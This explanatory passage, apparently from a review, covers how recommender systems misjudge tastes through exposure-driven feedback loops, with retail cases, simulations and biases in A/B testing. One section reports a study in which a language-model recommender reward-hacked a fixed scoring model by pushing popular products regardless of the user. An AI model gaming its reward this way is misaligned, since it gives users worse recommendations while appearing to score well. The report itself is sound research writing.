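where θᵤ is a list of numbers describing person *u*, βᵢ is a list describing film *i*, and A(u, i) is 1 if the system recommended the film to that person and 0 otherwise. For a film it did not recommend, the prediction is 0 whatever the person's taste, so the stored 0 has no effect on the estimates. If engineers leave A out of the formula, the same 0 becomes evidence of dislike, and training lowers θᵤ · βᵢ to fit it. Taobao's retrieval model does something similar on purpose when it learns to score items that shoppers never saw below items that they saw and ignored.

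A system may also not know everything a person has seen. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audited recommendations in a news app. Of the 11,440 clicks for which the app had stored a list of recommendations from the same day, only 11.29% were on articles in that list. Most clicks came through headlines, category pages and other parts of the app. So a person may have seen and passed over an item that isn't in the recommendation log.

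A model can overestimate a person's interest in categories they rarely see. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied Taobao's short-video feed and divided the clicks its ranking model predicted by the actual clicks. The ratio was 1.147 for categories that the feed had not shown the user recently and 1.042 for the rest, so on average the model overestimated interest in both groups, but more so in the unfamiliar categories. If models always treated unshown items as disliked, they should underrate those categories instead.

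Their explanation is that the model has almost no data linking the user to such a category, so its prediction moves towards the average for people who do engage with it, who are keener than most. Another reason is that this model learns overwhelmingly from items that users were shown, so its data contains few unshown items to treat as rejected.

The finding shows that recommenders don't always underrate what they don't show, but they may still seriously underestimate particular people's interests. Engineers can compare predictions with clicks only for videos that appeared in the feed, and videos tend to appear there because the model scored them highly, sometimes too highly. If the model wrongly gives a category a very low score for one person, the feed won't show it, and the mistake won't enter the average.

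### How errors spread between people and products

The errors described so far each involve one person and one item. Most recommenders also use what they learn about some people to make predictions about others. This lets them make a reasonable guess about a shopper who has clicked only a few times, but it also lets errors spread from one person's recommendations to another's.

In the film example, one viewer likes drama and horror and the other likes drama and science fiction, but the system has shown both only drama. A model that describes each viewer by a list of numbers, θᵤ, and has no other information about these two will learn the same list for both. It will then give every film the same score for both, and each high rating for drama will seem to confirm that their tastes are the same. Krauth and colleagues call this result homogenisation.

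A science fiction rating from the second viewer could have been evidence that some drama fans enjoy the genre, but the log contains no such rating. When a third viewer also likes both genres, the model therefore has less evidence for suggesting science fiction after the first drama.

A misleading click can spread more directly. Suppose a shop describes each person and product by two numbers, one for kitchen and one for sport, and predicts interest by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A keen cook has (0.6, 0.1), running shoes have (0, 1) and a fitness watch has (0, 0.9). The cook's predicted interest is 0.1 for the shoes and 0.09 for the watch. The cook then clicks on the shoes only because they are at the top of the page.

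The click counts as 1, so the prediction was 0.9 too low. The usual training step multiplies this error by a step size and by the product's numbers, then adds the results to the cook's numbers. With a step size of 0.2, chosen large to make the effect easy to see, the cook's number for sport rises from 0.1 to 0.28. The cook's score for the watch rises from 0.09 to 0.25, although the cook has never seen the watch.

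The same step also moves the shoes' numbers towards the cook's, to about (0.11, 1.02). For any other shopper with the numbers (0.6, 0.1), the predicted interest in running shoes rises from 0.1 to 0.17. If those shoppers see the shoes and ignore them, training will lower the score again. But if the shoes stay at the top of the page, people with little interest in running will keep clicking on them.

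Krauth and colleagues add a statistical reason why these errors build up. The most common training method pools the logs from all earlier versions of the model and treats them as independent. Because what the system showed people depended on their earlier responses, the pooled estimate of their preferences is biased.

### Do clicks follow exposure or quality?

If exposure strongly influences feedback, the items shown most often should collect the most feedback. *Fairness Begins with State* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in KuaiRec and KuaiRand-Pure, two public short-video datasets. In a linear fit, differences in videos' popularity accounted for more than 85% of the variation in their feedback (R² > 0.85). The paper concludes that the system learns what it has shown people rather than what they like.

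The measurements don't support that conclusion. Lu and colleagues measured popularity by the number of users who were shown a video, and feedback by the number who played it. More people can play a video if more people are shown it, so the two counts would rise together even if every decision to play depended only on quality. For example, if three videos are shown to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people, and 30%, 50% and 40% of them press play, the videos get 30, 500 and 4,000 plays. R² between the two counts is above 0.99, even though the second video is the best of the three, with the highest share of viewers pressing play.

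Using the share of people who play each video would remove this problem but leave another. A recommender that estimates quality well will show good videos to more people, so exposure and play rates will still be correlated. To separate the two, researchers need exposure that doesn't depend on the system's estimate of the video's quality. Both datasets include some exposure of this kind. KuaiRec has a block of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos with a response for every pair, and KuaiRand has videos that the platform inserted into feeds at random. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses the random insertions to compare pairs of videos of similar length that the same user saw on the same day. It warns that in ordinary recommender logs, an item's click rate mixes its appeal with its exposure.

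There is also evidence that many clicks on recommendations reflect an interest people already had. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, looked for products whose pages had a sudden surge of visitors while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed the same. Any additional clicks on the recommendations must then be due to the display. They estimated that at least 75% of recommendation clicks on these products would probably have happened anyway, through search for example. Most of the clicks on these products were therefore a fair sign of interest. The estimate doesn't show what people would have clicked on given different recommendations.

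### When exposure changes taste

So far we have assumed that people's tastes stay fixed while the model misjudges them. Jiang and colleagues instead study what happens when being shown an item changes how much a person likes it.

In their simulations, μ(a) is a person's interest in item *a*. If the system shows the item, the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). That is 50% when μ is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. A click raises the interest by a small amount δ, and a missing click lowers it by the same amount. Items that the system doesn't show stay as they were. If δ is positive, the expected change at each showing is

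δ × (2 × P(click) − 1).

This has the same sign as μ, so a mild liking or dislike tends to grow stronger.

Jiang and colleagues call a person's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. Let ‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖ be the distance between the interests at time *t* and the initial interests, over all items. There are two versions of the definition, and both require the condition to hold with probability 1:

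- weak degeneracy, lim sup ‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖ = ∞, which means that the distance eventually exceeds any limit but may shrink again afterwards;
- strong degeneracy, lim ‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖ = ∞, which means that the distance grows without limit and stays large.

They then prove that an item shown infinitely often produces weak degeneracy under mild conditions. Roughly, the interest needs a threshold above which it always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy follows if each change is also limited in size and the average push away from the threshold stays above some fixed amount once the interest is far from it. Infinite interest is a mathematical idealisation, and in behaviour it means that the chance of a click approaches 0% or 100%.

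The simulations had 100 items, and the system showed five at a time. Under every method except random display, the recommendations and the person's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. A system that knew the person's interests exactly made them extreme faster than systems that had to learn them through exploration, and random display was the slowest. Greater accuracy corrects a system's mistakes about a person's interests, but in this model it also makes the interests themselves change faster.

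Adding random noise to the exact system's scores slowed the change in interests only when the amount of noise was larger. A little noise sped it up, because the system came across items whose appeal grew more quickly. Regularly adding new items worked better, since the system could then limit how often it showed each one. With random display, interests stopped becoming extreme when the number of items grew in proportion to the square root of time. With Thompson sampling, one of the exploration methods, the number had to grow in direct proportion to time.

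These results depend on the rule for how interest changes, and nobody has established that real shoppers follow it. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) examines two variations. Adding random fluctuations to a person's interest does not prevent the drift. But if people sometimes lose interest for unrelated reasons, so that μ occasionally returns to a fresh starting value, the expected interest stays bounded. Someone who buys running shoes and then forgets about running for a year would fit this second variation better than the original rule.

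In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas a real recommender uses the response to one item to predict the response to similar ones. Their model adds this shared learning. They assume that people like items with positive scores slightly more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores slightly less. Each update then makes the system's description of the person more extreme. The process could stop only where the person has no preferences at all, and any small departure from that point grows.

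They also ran a three-week experiment at Facebook on users who had been seeing many videos with borderline nudity. The system cut the scores of such videos by 90% for about 37,000 of these users and left them unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treated users saw fewer of the videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Apparently the system had been showing them more of these videos than suited them. But the experiment did not measure their tastes, so it can't show whether the earlier videos had changed what they liked or the system had overestimated their interest from the start.

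### Why a log can fit both explanations

The same doubt applies to ordinary logs. Let a(t) be the item that the system shows at time *t* and r(t) the response. For any given history of a person's interests, the probability of the recorded responses is the product over time of

P(r(t) | a(t), interest in a(t) at time t).

This expression includes only interests in items the system showed, at the times it showed them. Two histories that agree on those interests give the log the same probability, however much they differ otherwise.

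Suppose a shopper has seen only running shoes for six months and has clicked on 6% of them. The log would be the same in two different cases. In the first, the shopper would have clicked on 10% of cookware throughout, and the system has missed this. In the second, the shopper would have clicked on 10% of cookware at the start, but months of looking at shoes have reduced that to 3%. The shop should show cookware again in the first case, but may do better with shoes in the second.

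A change in the click rate looks more informative, because a fixed taste should produce a steady rate. But a rise from 4% to 8% for running shoes has several possible causes:

| Possible cause | Interest in running shoes | Effect on the click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure increased the shopper's interest | doubled | 4% to 8% |
| The shoes moved to a place that the shopper looks at twice as often | unchanged | 4% to 8% |
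| The model became better at choosing which shoes to show | unchanged | 4% to 8% |
| The shopper joined a running club | doubled | 4% to 8% |

The shop can check the second explanation if it has recorded positions and knows their effects, and it can check the third by comparing the same pair of shoes over time. The first and fourth are both real changes in taste. They differ in whether the recommender was responsible, which the log can't show because it doesn't record the running club.

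Researchers can get further by assuming a rule for how tastes change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) gives conditions for recovering a person's original preferences from their responses, even though each recommendation changes those preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trains a model to estimate people's initial preferences and the preferences they would have had under different recommendations. Its estimates of initial preferences were about as good as those of an ideal method, even when its assumptions about how people choose were partly wrong. But such methods fill in the missing information with assumptions, and what those assumptions imply about items missing from the log can't be checked against the log. *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2021) acknowledges a related limit, that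 the data alone cannot determine the effect of recommending an item if the gaps in the data are not random.

The shop would have to show the shopper some cookware to find out whether they still like it. To find out whether the shoes had changed that interest, it would also need a comparable group of shoppers who had not spent six months looking at shoes.

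## Cases from online retail

To demonstrate that a feedback loop had misled a real shop's model, a study would have to follow the model through several versions. It would have to show that the model misjudged an interest, that its choices kept the log from recording data that would have corrected the mistake, and that later versions repeated it. The best-documented retail cases each cover only part of that sequence. Those from Stitch Fix, Alibaba, Amazon and Pinterest are field observations of real customers. Two other studies, a simulation and an offline training experiment, start from records of Amazon customers but observe no live shoppers.

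### Shorts in winter

Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer, selects clothes for its customers instead of having them browse a catalogue. An algorithm ranks the stock for each customer, and a human stylist picks a small set of items to send. Zielnicki reports in *Simulacra And Selection*, a post on the company's technical blog, that the algorithm has long tended to give shorts high scores in the middle of winter.

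The reason lies in what the algorithm estimates. Stitch Fix learns whether a customer likes an item only if a stylist sends it, so the company trains the model to estimate

P(likes the item | customer's details, a stylist sends it)

rather than

P(likes the item | customer's details).

In winter, stylists send shorts only for a good reason, such as a customer's request for something to wear on a tropical cruise. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 1,000 customers, 20 of whom are going on a cruise. Sixteen of those 20 would like a pair of shorts, and so would 20 of the other 980. Stylists send shorts only to the 20 travellers, so the success rate in the log is 80%. If they had sent shorts to everyone, the rate would have been 3.6%, but the model cannot learn this from the log.

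The 80% figure is correct for shorts that a stylist chose to send. Someone would infer a false interest from it only by reading it as the chance that any given one of these customers wants shorts.

The case is weak evidence of a loop. The model does influence its future training data, because stylists work from its ranking. But the high score for shorts lasts because stylists ignore it, not because it leads them to send more shorts. If they followed the ranking, most customers would dislike the shorts and the score would fall. The stylists' judgement protects customers from the model's mistake, but it also keeps evidence of the mistake out of the log. Stylists also spend a fair part of their day passing over items that clearly don't suit the customer.

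An obvious remedy is to estimate the second probability instead. The Heckman correction, a technique from social science, does this by modelling how cases get into a sample and adjusting the results. Zielnicki reports that the team's attempts at such corrections "never delivered the outcomes we thought should be possible", and offers a parable to explain why. In it, a beautiful blouse fits very few people, but stylists who see it can hardly resist sending it. The algorithm ranks the blouse low because of its poor fit, so the stylists don't see it.

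Some invented numbers show how a correction could undo this:

| | Customers who like it when a stylist sends it | Customers who would like it if everyone got one |
|---|---|---|
| Beautiful blouse | 40% | 38% |
| Plain top | 60% | 35% |

Stylists send the blouse to almost anyone, so its corrected and uncorrected figures are close. They send the plain top only to customers it clearly suits, so its figure drops sharply after correction. The plain top ranks first before correction, and the blouse ranks first after it. But a stylist still makes the final choice. If the blouse ranks first, the stylist sends it and 40% of customers like it. If the plain top ranks first, the stylist sends it only to customers it suits, and 60% of them like it. The uncorrected score, which depends on the stylist's choice, is therefore more useful to a stylist, even though it is less accurate for customers in general.

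Zielnicki admits that it is hard to know whether this is the real reason, and the post gives no measurements. But it shows that a correction can be right in theory and still make a ranking worse for users.

Stitch Fix then trained a second model to predict which set of items a stylist would choose, adjusted the predicted set towards what customers tend to like, and gave the result to stylists to edit. Zielnicki notes that the company's estimates of what customers like come from items that stylists chose, so the estimates become unreliable if the adjustment moves the set too far from what a stylist would choose.

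### New products at Alibaba

On Alibaba's display advertising platform, predicted click rates help determine which items shoppers see. In *Adversarial Gradient Driven Exploration for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2021) examined how an item's click rate changes as its impressions accumulate. Among items with more than 14,000 impressions, a new item needed about 10,000 on average before its click rate settled.

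Chance explains part of the delay, since a few lucky or unlucky impressions can distort an early click rate. But Wu and colleagues averaged their curve over many items, which should cancel out much of this noise. So the click rate probably also settles slowly because the audience changes as the model learns which people to show each item to.

An item that the model ranks low may never get 10,000 impressions, so the model's estimate for it may never become reliable. The 10,000 figure can't be used to estimate how often low scores are wrong, because it comes only from items that the platform kept showing. An item that dropped out after 200 impressions is not in the sample, even if it might have done well later.

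Wu and colleagues' exploration method doesn't help the lowest-ranked items either, because it explores an item only if its predicted click rate is above average. They reason that exploring an item with a very low click rate would waste impressions, since the item still wouldn't make it onto the page after the model had learned its exact rate. That is sensible if the low prediction is roughly right, but if it is badly wrong, like the estimate for cookware in the two-category shop, the item doesn't get the impressions that would reveal the mistake.

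Many new products get far fewer than 10,000 impressions. *AliBoost* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 41.1% of new items on Alibaba's platforms still had fewer than 10 views a day a month after launch. At 10 views a day, an item would take 1,000 days to reach 10,000. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different parts of Alibaba's business.

An item may get little exposure even if the model is right about it. Shen and colleagues give one reason: shoppers tend to prefer popular products, even when two items have the same content and description. They also blame a lack of initial exposure, which is closer to a feedback loop. In their account, an item that does well when the system first promotes it gets further exposure from the ordinary recommender, while an item that does badly may get no more.

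The AliBoost system gives new items extra impressions in stages. With AliBoost, the share of items with fewer than 10 daily views fell to 24.5%, and clicks on new items and the value of their sales both rose by more than 60% within 180 days. These results suggest that some of the neglected products could attract buyers. They don't show how many the old system had underrated, because extra impressions would bring some clicks even to items it had ranked correctly.

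AliBoost can also drop a good item too early, which is the mistake it is meant to prevent. To reach the next stage, an item must beat the average click rate in its category by a set margin, or it leaves the programme. Suppose the category average is 5%, the threshold is 6% and the first stage lasts 100 impressions. An item with a true click rate of 7% should pass, but it has a 29% chance of getting fewer than six clicks and being dropped.

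Fan and other engineers on Taobao's feed have tried a more cautious approach. Recommender systems routinely discard the scores of items that they rank but have no room to show. The engineers save the high-scoring items from this group for 30 days and put them back among the candidates on later visits. They chose this method after finding that simply giving more exposure to unfamiliar content often backfired. By November 2026, it had run for more than six months on a feed with tens of millions of daily users. Because the method saves only items that the model already scores highly, it can't correct the mistake when the model wrongly scores a category low for a shopper.

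### What clicks on Amazon's recommendations measure

Amazon's recommender selects the products that appear on other products' pages under "Customers who bought this also bought". A shopper looking at winter gloves may click on a recommended hat after already planning to search for one, so the click may not be a response to the recommendation. Sharma and colleagues estimated that, for the products they studied, at least 75% of clicks on these recommendations would have happened without the recommendation.

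They used browsing records from September 2013 to May 2014 from people who had installed a Microsoft browser toolbar and agreed to share their history. The records covered 2.1 million users and 23.4 million visits to Amazon's product pages. Amazon's web addresses showed whether a visitor had arrived through a recommendation or another way, such as a search.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for sudden surges. A product qualified on a day when its visits were at least five times its median, five times the previous day's figure and five times the average of the week before. They found 4,774 surges on 4,126 products. They kept the roughly 90% in which direct visits to the recommended products stayed fairly steady, varying by no more than 30% of the size of the surge. With demand for the recommended product steady, the click rate due to the display is

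additional clicks on the recommendation / additional visits to the page.

Suppose visits to a page rise from 100 to 500 in a day, and clicks on its recommendations rise from 12 to 24. The 400 extra visits brought 12 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the previous day's 100 visits account for 3 of that day's 12 clicks. The other 9 came from people who would have found the product anyway.

The actual estimate was also about 3%, so roughly a quarter of recommendation clicks on these products were causal. As a rough check, Sharma and colleagues applied this fraction to all recommendation traffic, which was about 30% of visits in their data, and concluded that recommendations caused about 8% of visits. That agrees with an experiment they cite by Belluf and colleagues, who randomly showed or hid recommendations for 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site. Recommendations raised page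 views per user by 5–9%.

The products with surges were more popular than average, and ebooks made up a disproportionate share of them. Requiring steady direct visits also favoured recommended products that few people wanted, which lowers the estimated click rate. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016), in *Split-door criterion*, reduced the first problem by no longer requiring a surge. They looked instead for 15-day periods in which visits to a product varied independently of direct visits to the item recommended beside it. They found more than 7,000 such cases, and the products involved closely matched the overall mix of categories. Displaying the recommendation caused clicks on 2.6% of visits, compared with an ordinary click rate of 9.6%. Depending on the category, 50–80% of the recommendation traffic would have occurred anyway.

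Both studies measure the effect of displaying a recommendation, but neither tests for a feedback loop, since they don't observe how Amazon's model changed after learning from the clicks. The recommendation list also depends on the product page, not the viewer, so it reveals little about how Amazon judges individual tastes.

Still, the results suggest that searches and other visits could weaken a loop considerably. They help mainly with products people already know they want. A shopper who has never thought of buying a pasta machine won't search for one, so the log may record an interest in pasta machines only if the recommender shows one.

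### A slow drift at Pinterest

*Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes a model that decides when to trigger shopping content on Pinterest. During the experiments, Pinterest's engineers noticed that the share of occasions on which the model triggered this content drifted slowly downwards from month to month.

The paper describes one way a loop could arise. If the model relies heavily on a person's recent shopping activity, showing them less shopping content would leave less activity to record, and the model would then show even less. This loop would run through the model's inputs, so it could happen between training runs, even if the training data were a fair sample.

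The drift is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. A seasonal fall in shopping would produce much the same drift, and the paper leaves a formal analysis of the loop to later work. The engineers found no significant change in overall engagement and no harm from the drift. But overall engagement might not reveal the missing clicks of a few people who wanted shopping content and no longer saw it.

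### Two years of simulated shopping

A simulation can follow a recommender through many rounds of retraining, which the field reports don't do. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) began with real Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. They used the first six months to set up each recommender and then simulated the next two years day by day. The dates and number of purchases matched the real records, but the simulation determined what each person bought.

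For each purchase, the simulated shopper follows the recommender with probability η, the adoption rate, and picks from its list of 20 categories. Otherwise, the shopper picks from a separate set, of which 40% are categories popular with everyone, 40% come from the shopper's own past purchases and 20% are unfamiliar. After each simulated month, the recommender trains on the latest four months of purchases, including those it prompted, which closes the feedback loop. Barlacchi and colleagues ran this simulation for six recommenders and a simple popularity ranking, with adoption rates from 0 to 1.

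They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when they are concentrated. At the end of the two years, individual shoppers who had followed recommendations more often had spread their purchases more evenly. Compared with no adoption, full adoption lowered the average individual Gini coefficient by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. The coefficient hardly changed for shoppers who bought little.

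For the shop as a whole, most recommenders had the opposite effect and concentrated purchases on fewer categories. The LightGCN model reduced collective diversity by 28%. At full adoption, it recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases rose by 110%. But not every model converges on the same few products when retrained on its own recommendations. NeuMF, the most accurate model in the test, ended with about the same collective diversity as with no adoption, and it made shoppers' purchases less alike.

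Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, revised the study four months later and changed its main conclusion:

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Amazon purchases | Amazon purchases and music listening on Last.fm |
| Amazon shoppers | 2,191 | 1,021 |
| Data for monthly retraining | latest four months | all data in the first year, then the latest 12 months plus the initial data |
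| Recommenders | six and a popularity ranking | eight |
| Individual diversity | rises with adoption | generally rises with adoption, only mildly on Amazon, but falls over time |
| Collective diversity | falls with adoption for most models | generally falls with adoption on Amazon, changes little on Last.fm |

The new analysis fixed the adoption rate and followed the shoppers month by month. Individual diversity fell throughout the two years at every adoption rate and in both datasets. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the earlier increase in individual diversity illusory.

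That conclusion goes too far. One of the adoption rates is zero, and shoppers at that rate never follow a recommendation, so the recommender can't be narrowing their purchases. The rule for independent choices, which draws heavily on past purchases and popular categories, may be part of the cause. The Gini coefficient can also rise as purchases accumulate. A shopper who is always three times as likely to buy coffee as tea has a coefficient of 0 after buying each once, but 0.25 after 30 purchases of coffee and 10 of tea. Comparing adoption rates at the end of the run, as the October version did, isolates the recommender's effect better.

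Another weakness of the individual Gini coefficient is that it includes only categories a person has bought, so someone who bought nothing but running shoes would score 0, the same as someone who bought 20 categories once each. The coefficient can therefore fall even if shoppers discover nothing new. Barlacchi and colleagues make a similar point about one recommender on Last.fm, where people spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

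The simulated shoppers also have no fixed preferences that a model could get wrong. How much a shopper values a category, such as cookware or shoes, depends on its popularity, the shopper's past purchases and chance. The results show that retraining can concentrate purchases under these assumptions, but they can't establish how often a recommender would wrongly attribute an interest to a real person.

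### Narrowing without a loop

Recommendations can also become narrower without a feedback loop. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to suggest a person's next product from their history. They first trained it on Amazon customers' records in beauty and sports. They then used reinforcement learning, with a conventional recommender scoring the model's suggestions. High scores made similar suggestions more likely.

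To see how varied the suggestions were, Li and colleagues counted the different products that the model ranked first for at least one test user. With one of two methods for representing products, the results were:

| | Test users | Different top products before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 15,750 | 1,317 | 837 |
| Sports | 19,679 | 840 | 169 |

In sports, each top product went to about 23 users on average before this training and 116 after it. Across both categories and both methods, the number of different top products fell by 36–80%. Accuracy barely changed in beauty, where the share of users whose actual next product appeared in the top ten went from 8.5% to 8.4%. But among users whose next product was moderately popular, the hit rate fell by about 9–56% across the four combinations of category and method.

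The scoring model was not simply recommending the same products to everyone. When Li and colleagues used it to rank products directly, it put 3,407 different products first in beauty and 1,356 in sports. The problem came from using its scores as rewards. They split each score into two parts:

score(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here m(i) is the average score of product *i* over many users, and ε(u, i) is how far user *u*'s score differs from that average. A product with a high average gets a high reward for almost any user, so suggesting it more often can raise the reward even if the language model learns nothing about the user. Training on m(i) alone left only 32 different top products in beauty and 15 in sports, compared with 1,830 and 699 after training on ε(u, i) alone.

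The suggestions narrowed in this experiment because of the way the language model learned from fixed scores. The process resembles a closed loop in that the model's suggestions determined which rewards it received, and those rewards shaped its next suggestions. But the scoring model stayed the same throughout, and no shopper saw or responded to the suggestions. For the experiment to become a loop, shoppers would have to see the suggestions, and the scoring model would have to learn from their responses. A shop that sees its recommendations narrow after an update therefore can't conclude that a feedback loop is responsible.

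## Why routine tests can miss the problem

A model can predict clicks accurately and still misjudge many of the people who use it. In the two-category shop, the model wrongly drops cookware for at least 230 of every 1,000 groups, yet its long-run predictions for the items on the page are right for all of them. The harmful mistake is the low estimate for cookware, which those groups never see.

### Offline tests reward agreement with the old model

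A common offline test checks how often a new model's top-ranked item is the one the shopper clicked. Suppose the old model showed shoes 900 times and cookware 100 times to one group of shoppers. The shop then uses the resulting log to compare two new models, one that recommends shoes and one that recommends cookware.

| Model recommends | Times shown in the log | Clicks in the log | Offline score (share of all logged clicks) | Clicks per 1,000 live visits |
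|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 900 | 54 | 84% | 60 |
| Cookware | 100 | 10 | 16% | 100 |

The shoe model wins the offline test easily because it favors shoes, as the old model did, although the cookware model would get two-thirds more clicks from live shoppers. Dividing clicks by impressions would correct the result here. But if the old model had never shown cookware, the log would contain no cookware impressions or clicks, and the cookware model would score zero.

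*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) finds that a very small minority of items, which the existing system shows often, can distort a comparison of many models. The paper proposes a different evaluation method and checks it against tests on randomly shown items. The new method's ranking of the models agreed with the ranking from those tests better than the standard method's did, by 14% on one dataset and 40% on another.

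Pinterest's offline test avoids part of the problem. For each past visit, the new model rescores only the pins that the person saw, and the engineers measure how well the scores match what the person did. Ranking unseen pins highly therefore neither raises nor lowers a model's result. Liu and colleagues compared this test with the results of their past A/B tests. The offline test predicted clicks extremely well but had trouble predicting saves, which they most wanted to increase, so they use it only as a rough check before a live experiment.

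### How one version's data reaches the other

An A/B test uses live responses, so it avoids the offline test's bias towards the old model's choices. It is meant to predict what would happen if everyone got version A or everyone got version B. But Jeunen (2023) points out in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* that the versions typically learn from pooled data, so engineers can't be sure that one doesn't affect the other. If version B recommends an unfamiliar product and shoppers like it, version A can start recommending it too. The measured difference between the versions then shrinks, even though version A might never have recommended the product on its own.

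Pinterest's Related Pins has a component that could cause this kind of leak. The component, Memboost, takes the position-corrected score described earlier, which is based on past clicks and saves, and uses it to adjust each pin's ranking:

new score = original score + γ × Memboost score

Here γ determines how much weight the stored record gets. If an experimental ranking model shows people a good pin, their clicks and saves enter the record, and Memboost can then rank the same pin higher for the control group. Old experiments also become harder to repeat, because Memboost may already have stored the first run's successes.

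Memboost can also hide failures. Another part of it, Memboost insertion, puts back the pins with the best records if they are missing from the results. If a faulty new model drops these pins, insertion restores them, so the A/B test may show no harm. Insertion can also keep a pin in circulation indefinitely after the rest of the system has stopped selecting it. Liu and colleagues describe these effects as risks but do not measure them. They kept Memboost because it greatly increased engagement, but were looking for alternatives to insertion.

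In some cases, sharing data makes the worse version win. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove this for tests of greedy recommendation against several standard exploration methods. The two-category shop can illustrate how it happens. Suppose version A is greedy, while version B picks a category at random on 10% of visits and otherwise shows the one with the higher observed click rate. Their long-run click rates would be:

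| | Version A (greedy) | Version B (explores) |
|---|---|---|
| Each version launched alone | at most 9.1% | 9.8% |
| A/B test with pooled data | 10% | 9.8% |

On its own, version A stops showing cookware to at least 23% of groups, so its average click rate is at most 0.77 × 10% + 0.23 × 6%, or 9.1%. Version B eventually learns that cookware is better but still shows shoes on 5% of visits, which gives it 9.8%. In the A/B test, version B's random displays correct the estimate for cookware in both versions. Version A then gets 10% because it shows cookware on every visit, and the shop launches it. The shop keeps what it has learned about cookware, but it no longer has version B's random displays to correct early mistakes about new products.

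Li and colleagues find that the test still picks the right winner if the worse version explores too much. To detect cases where the worse version explores too little, they suggest watching overall performance as the shop gives the apparent winner more traffic. If performance falls, the test has probably picked the wrong version. In the two-category shop, this warning could come late, because even a small group of shoppers on version B would eventually correct the estimate for cookware.

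Pooled data can also make a version look worse than it is. Suppose version B has data on who has just moved house and shows cookware mainly to those people, who often click on it. Version A, which lacks this data, learns from the pooled log that cookware has a high click rate and shows it to everyone, much as Stitch Fix's model overrated shorts in winter. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test in which only one version uses a certain input. The version without the input kept making poor choices as long as both trained on the pooled log. Training it on its own log solved the problem but left it with less data.

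### Evidence of leakage

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, use the term symbiosis bias for the error that shared data causes in an A/B test. They found signs of it in an experiment on a large commercial recommender that assigned whole countries to one of two versions. The new version recommended more recently published content. If data from the treated countries was leaking into the control countries, the effect should have been largest in control countries whose users' interests were most similar to those of users in treated countries. Consumption of recent content did rise more in those control countries. Among the treated countries, overlap in interests with other treated countries made almost no difference.

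This correlation comes from comparing periods before and during the experiment, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't rigorous proof. It also doesn't show how much the leak changed the estimated benefit of the new version. To examine the size of the bias, they simulated 100 users and 1,000 items and compared each A/B test with the result of giving everyone the same algorithm. In the worst cases, pooled data exaggerated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly ten times. A shop shouldn't expect errors that large, because two of the four simulated algorithms were extreme cases. One recommended items at random, and the other had exact data on everyone's tastes.

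*Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (Guo, Naeff and colleagues, 2023) describes a field test at Meta of a short-video recommender that gave extra weight to topics it had seldom shown a person. For the first three weeks, the test and control groups used a ranking model trained on everyone's data. The test group played more videos than the control group, but the gain began to fade. For the next two weeks, each group had a model trained only on its own data, and the gain grew again. It stayed around 0.5% overall.

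Leakage would produce that pattern, because the control group could benefit from the exploration only while the groups shared a model. But the two phases took place at different times. Some of the early gain may also have come from the novelty of the new topics and would have faded anyway.

### Training each version on its own data

Alibaba's engineers also separated the data when they tested an exploration method on the company's display advertising platform in October 2020. *Exploration in Online Advertising Systems with Deep Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes their sample-isolation mechanism, which labels each record in real time with the model and strategy that produced it, so each version can learn only from its own records. The paper reports higher revenue from the new method after two weeks.

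Du and colleagues do not quantify the loss of data, but it can be large. A version that serves 5% of traffic gets only 5% of the new records. Wu and colleagues found that a new item on the same platform needed about 10,000 impressions before its click rate settled. If an item gets 10,000 impressions a day across the whole platform, a version with 5% of the traffic would need 20 days to collect that many, which is longer than the test lasted.

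Less data can also bias the comparison. Brennan and colleagues use a simple model in which the benefit of data grows in proportion to its amount, and data from either version helps both equally. Let *d* be version B's direct advantage over version A, and let *g* be the additional advantage it would have if everyone's data came from B instead of A. With equal groups and the same catalogue for both, the results are:

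- true difference between launching B and launching A: *d* + *g*
- A/B test with pooled data: *d*
- A/B test with separate data: *d* + *g*/2

A test that pools the data misses all of *g*, because both versions learn from the same records. Separating the data recovers only half of *g*, because each version has half the records it would have after a full launch. If the groups are unequal, the version with the smaller group is at a further disadvantage because it has fewer records to learn from. Engineers can avoid this by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving out the other users.

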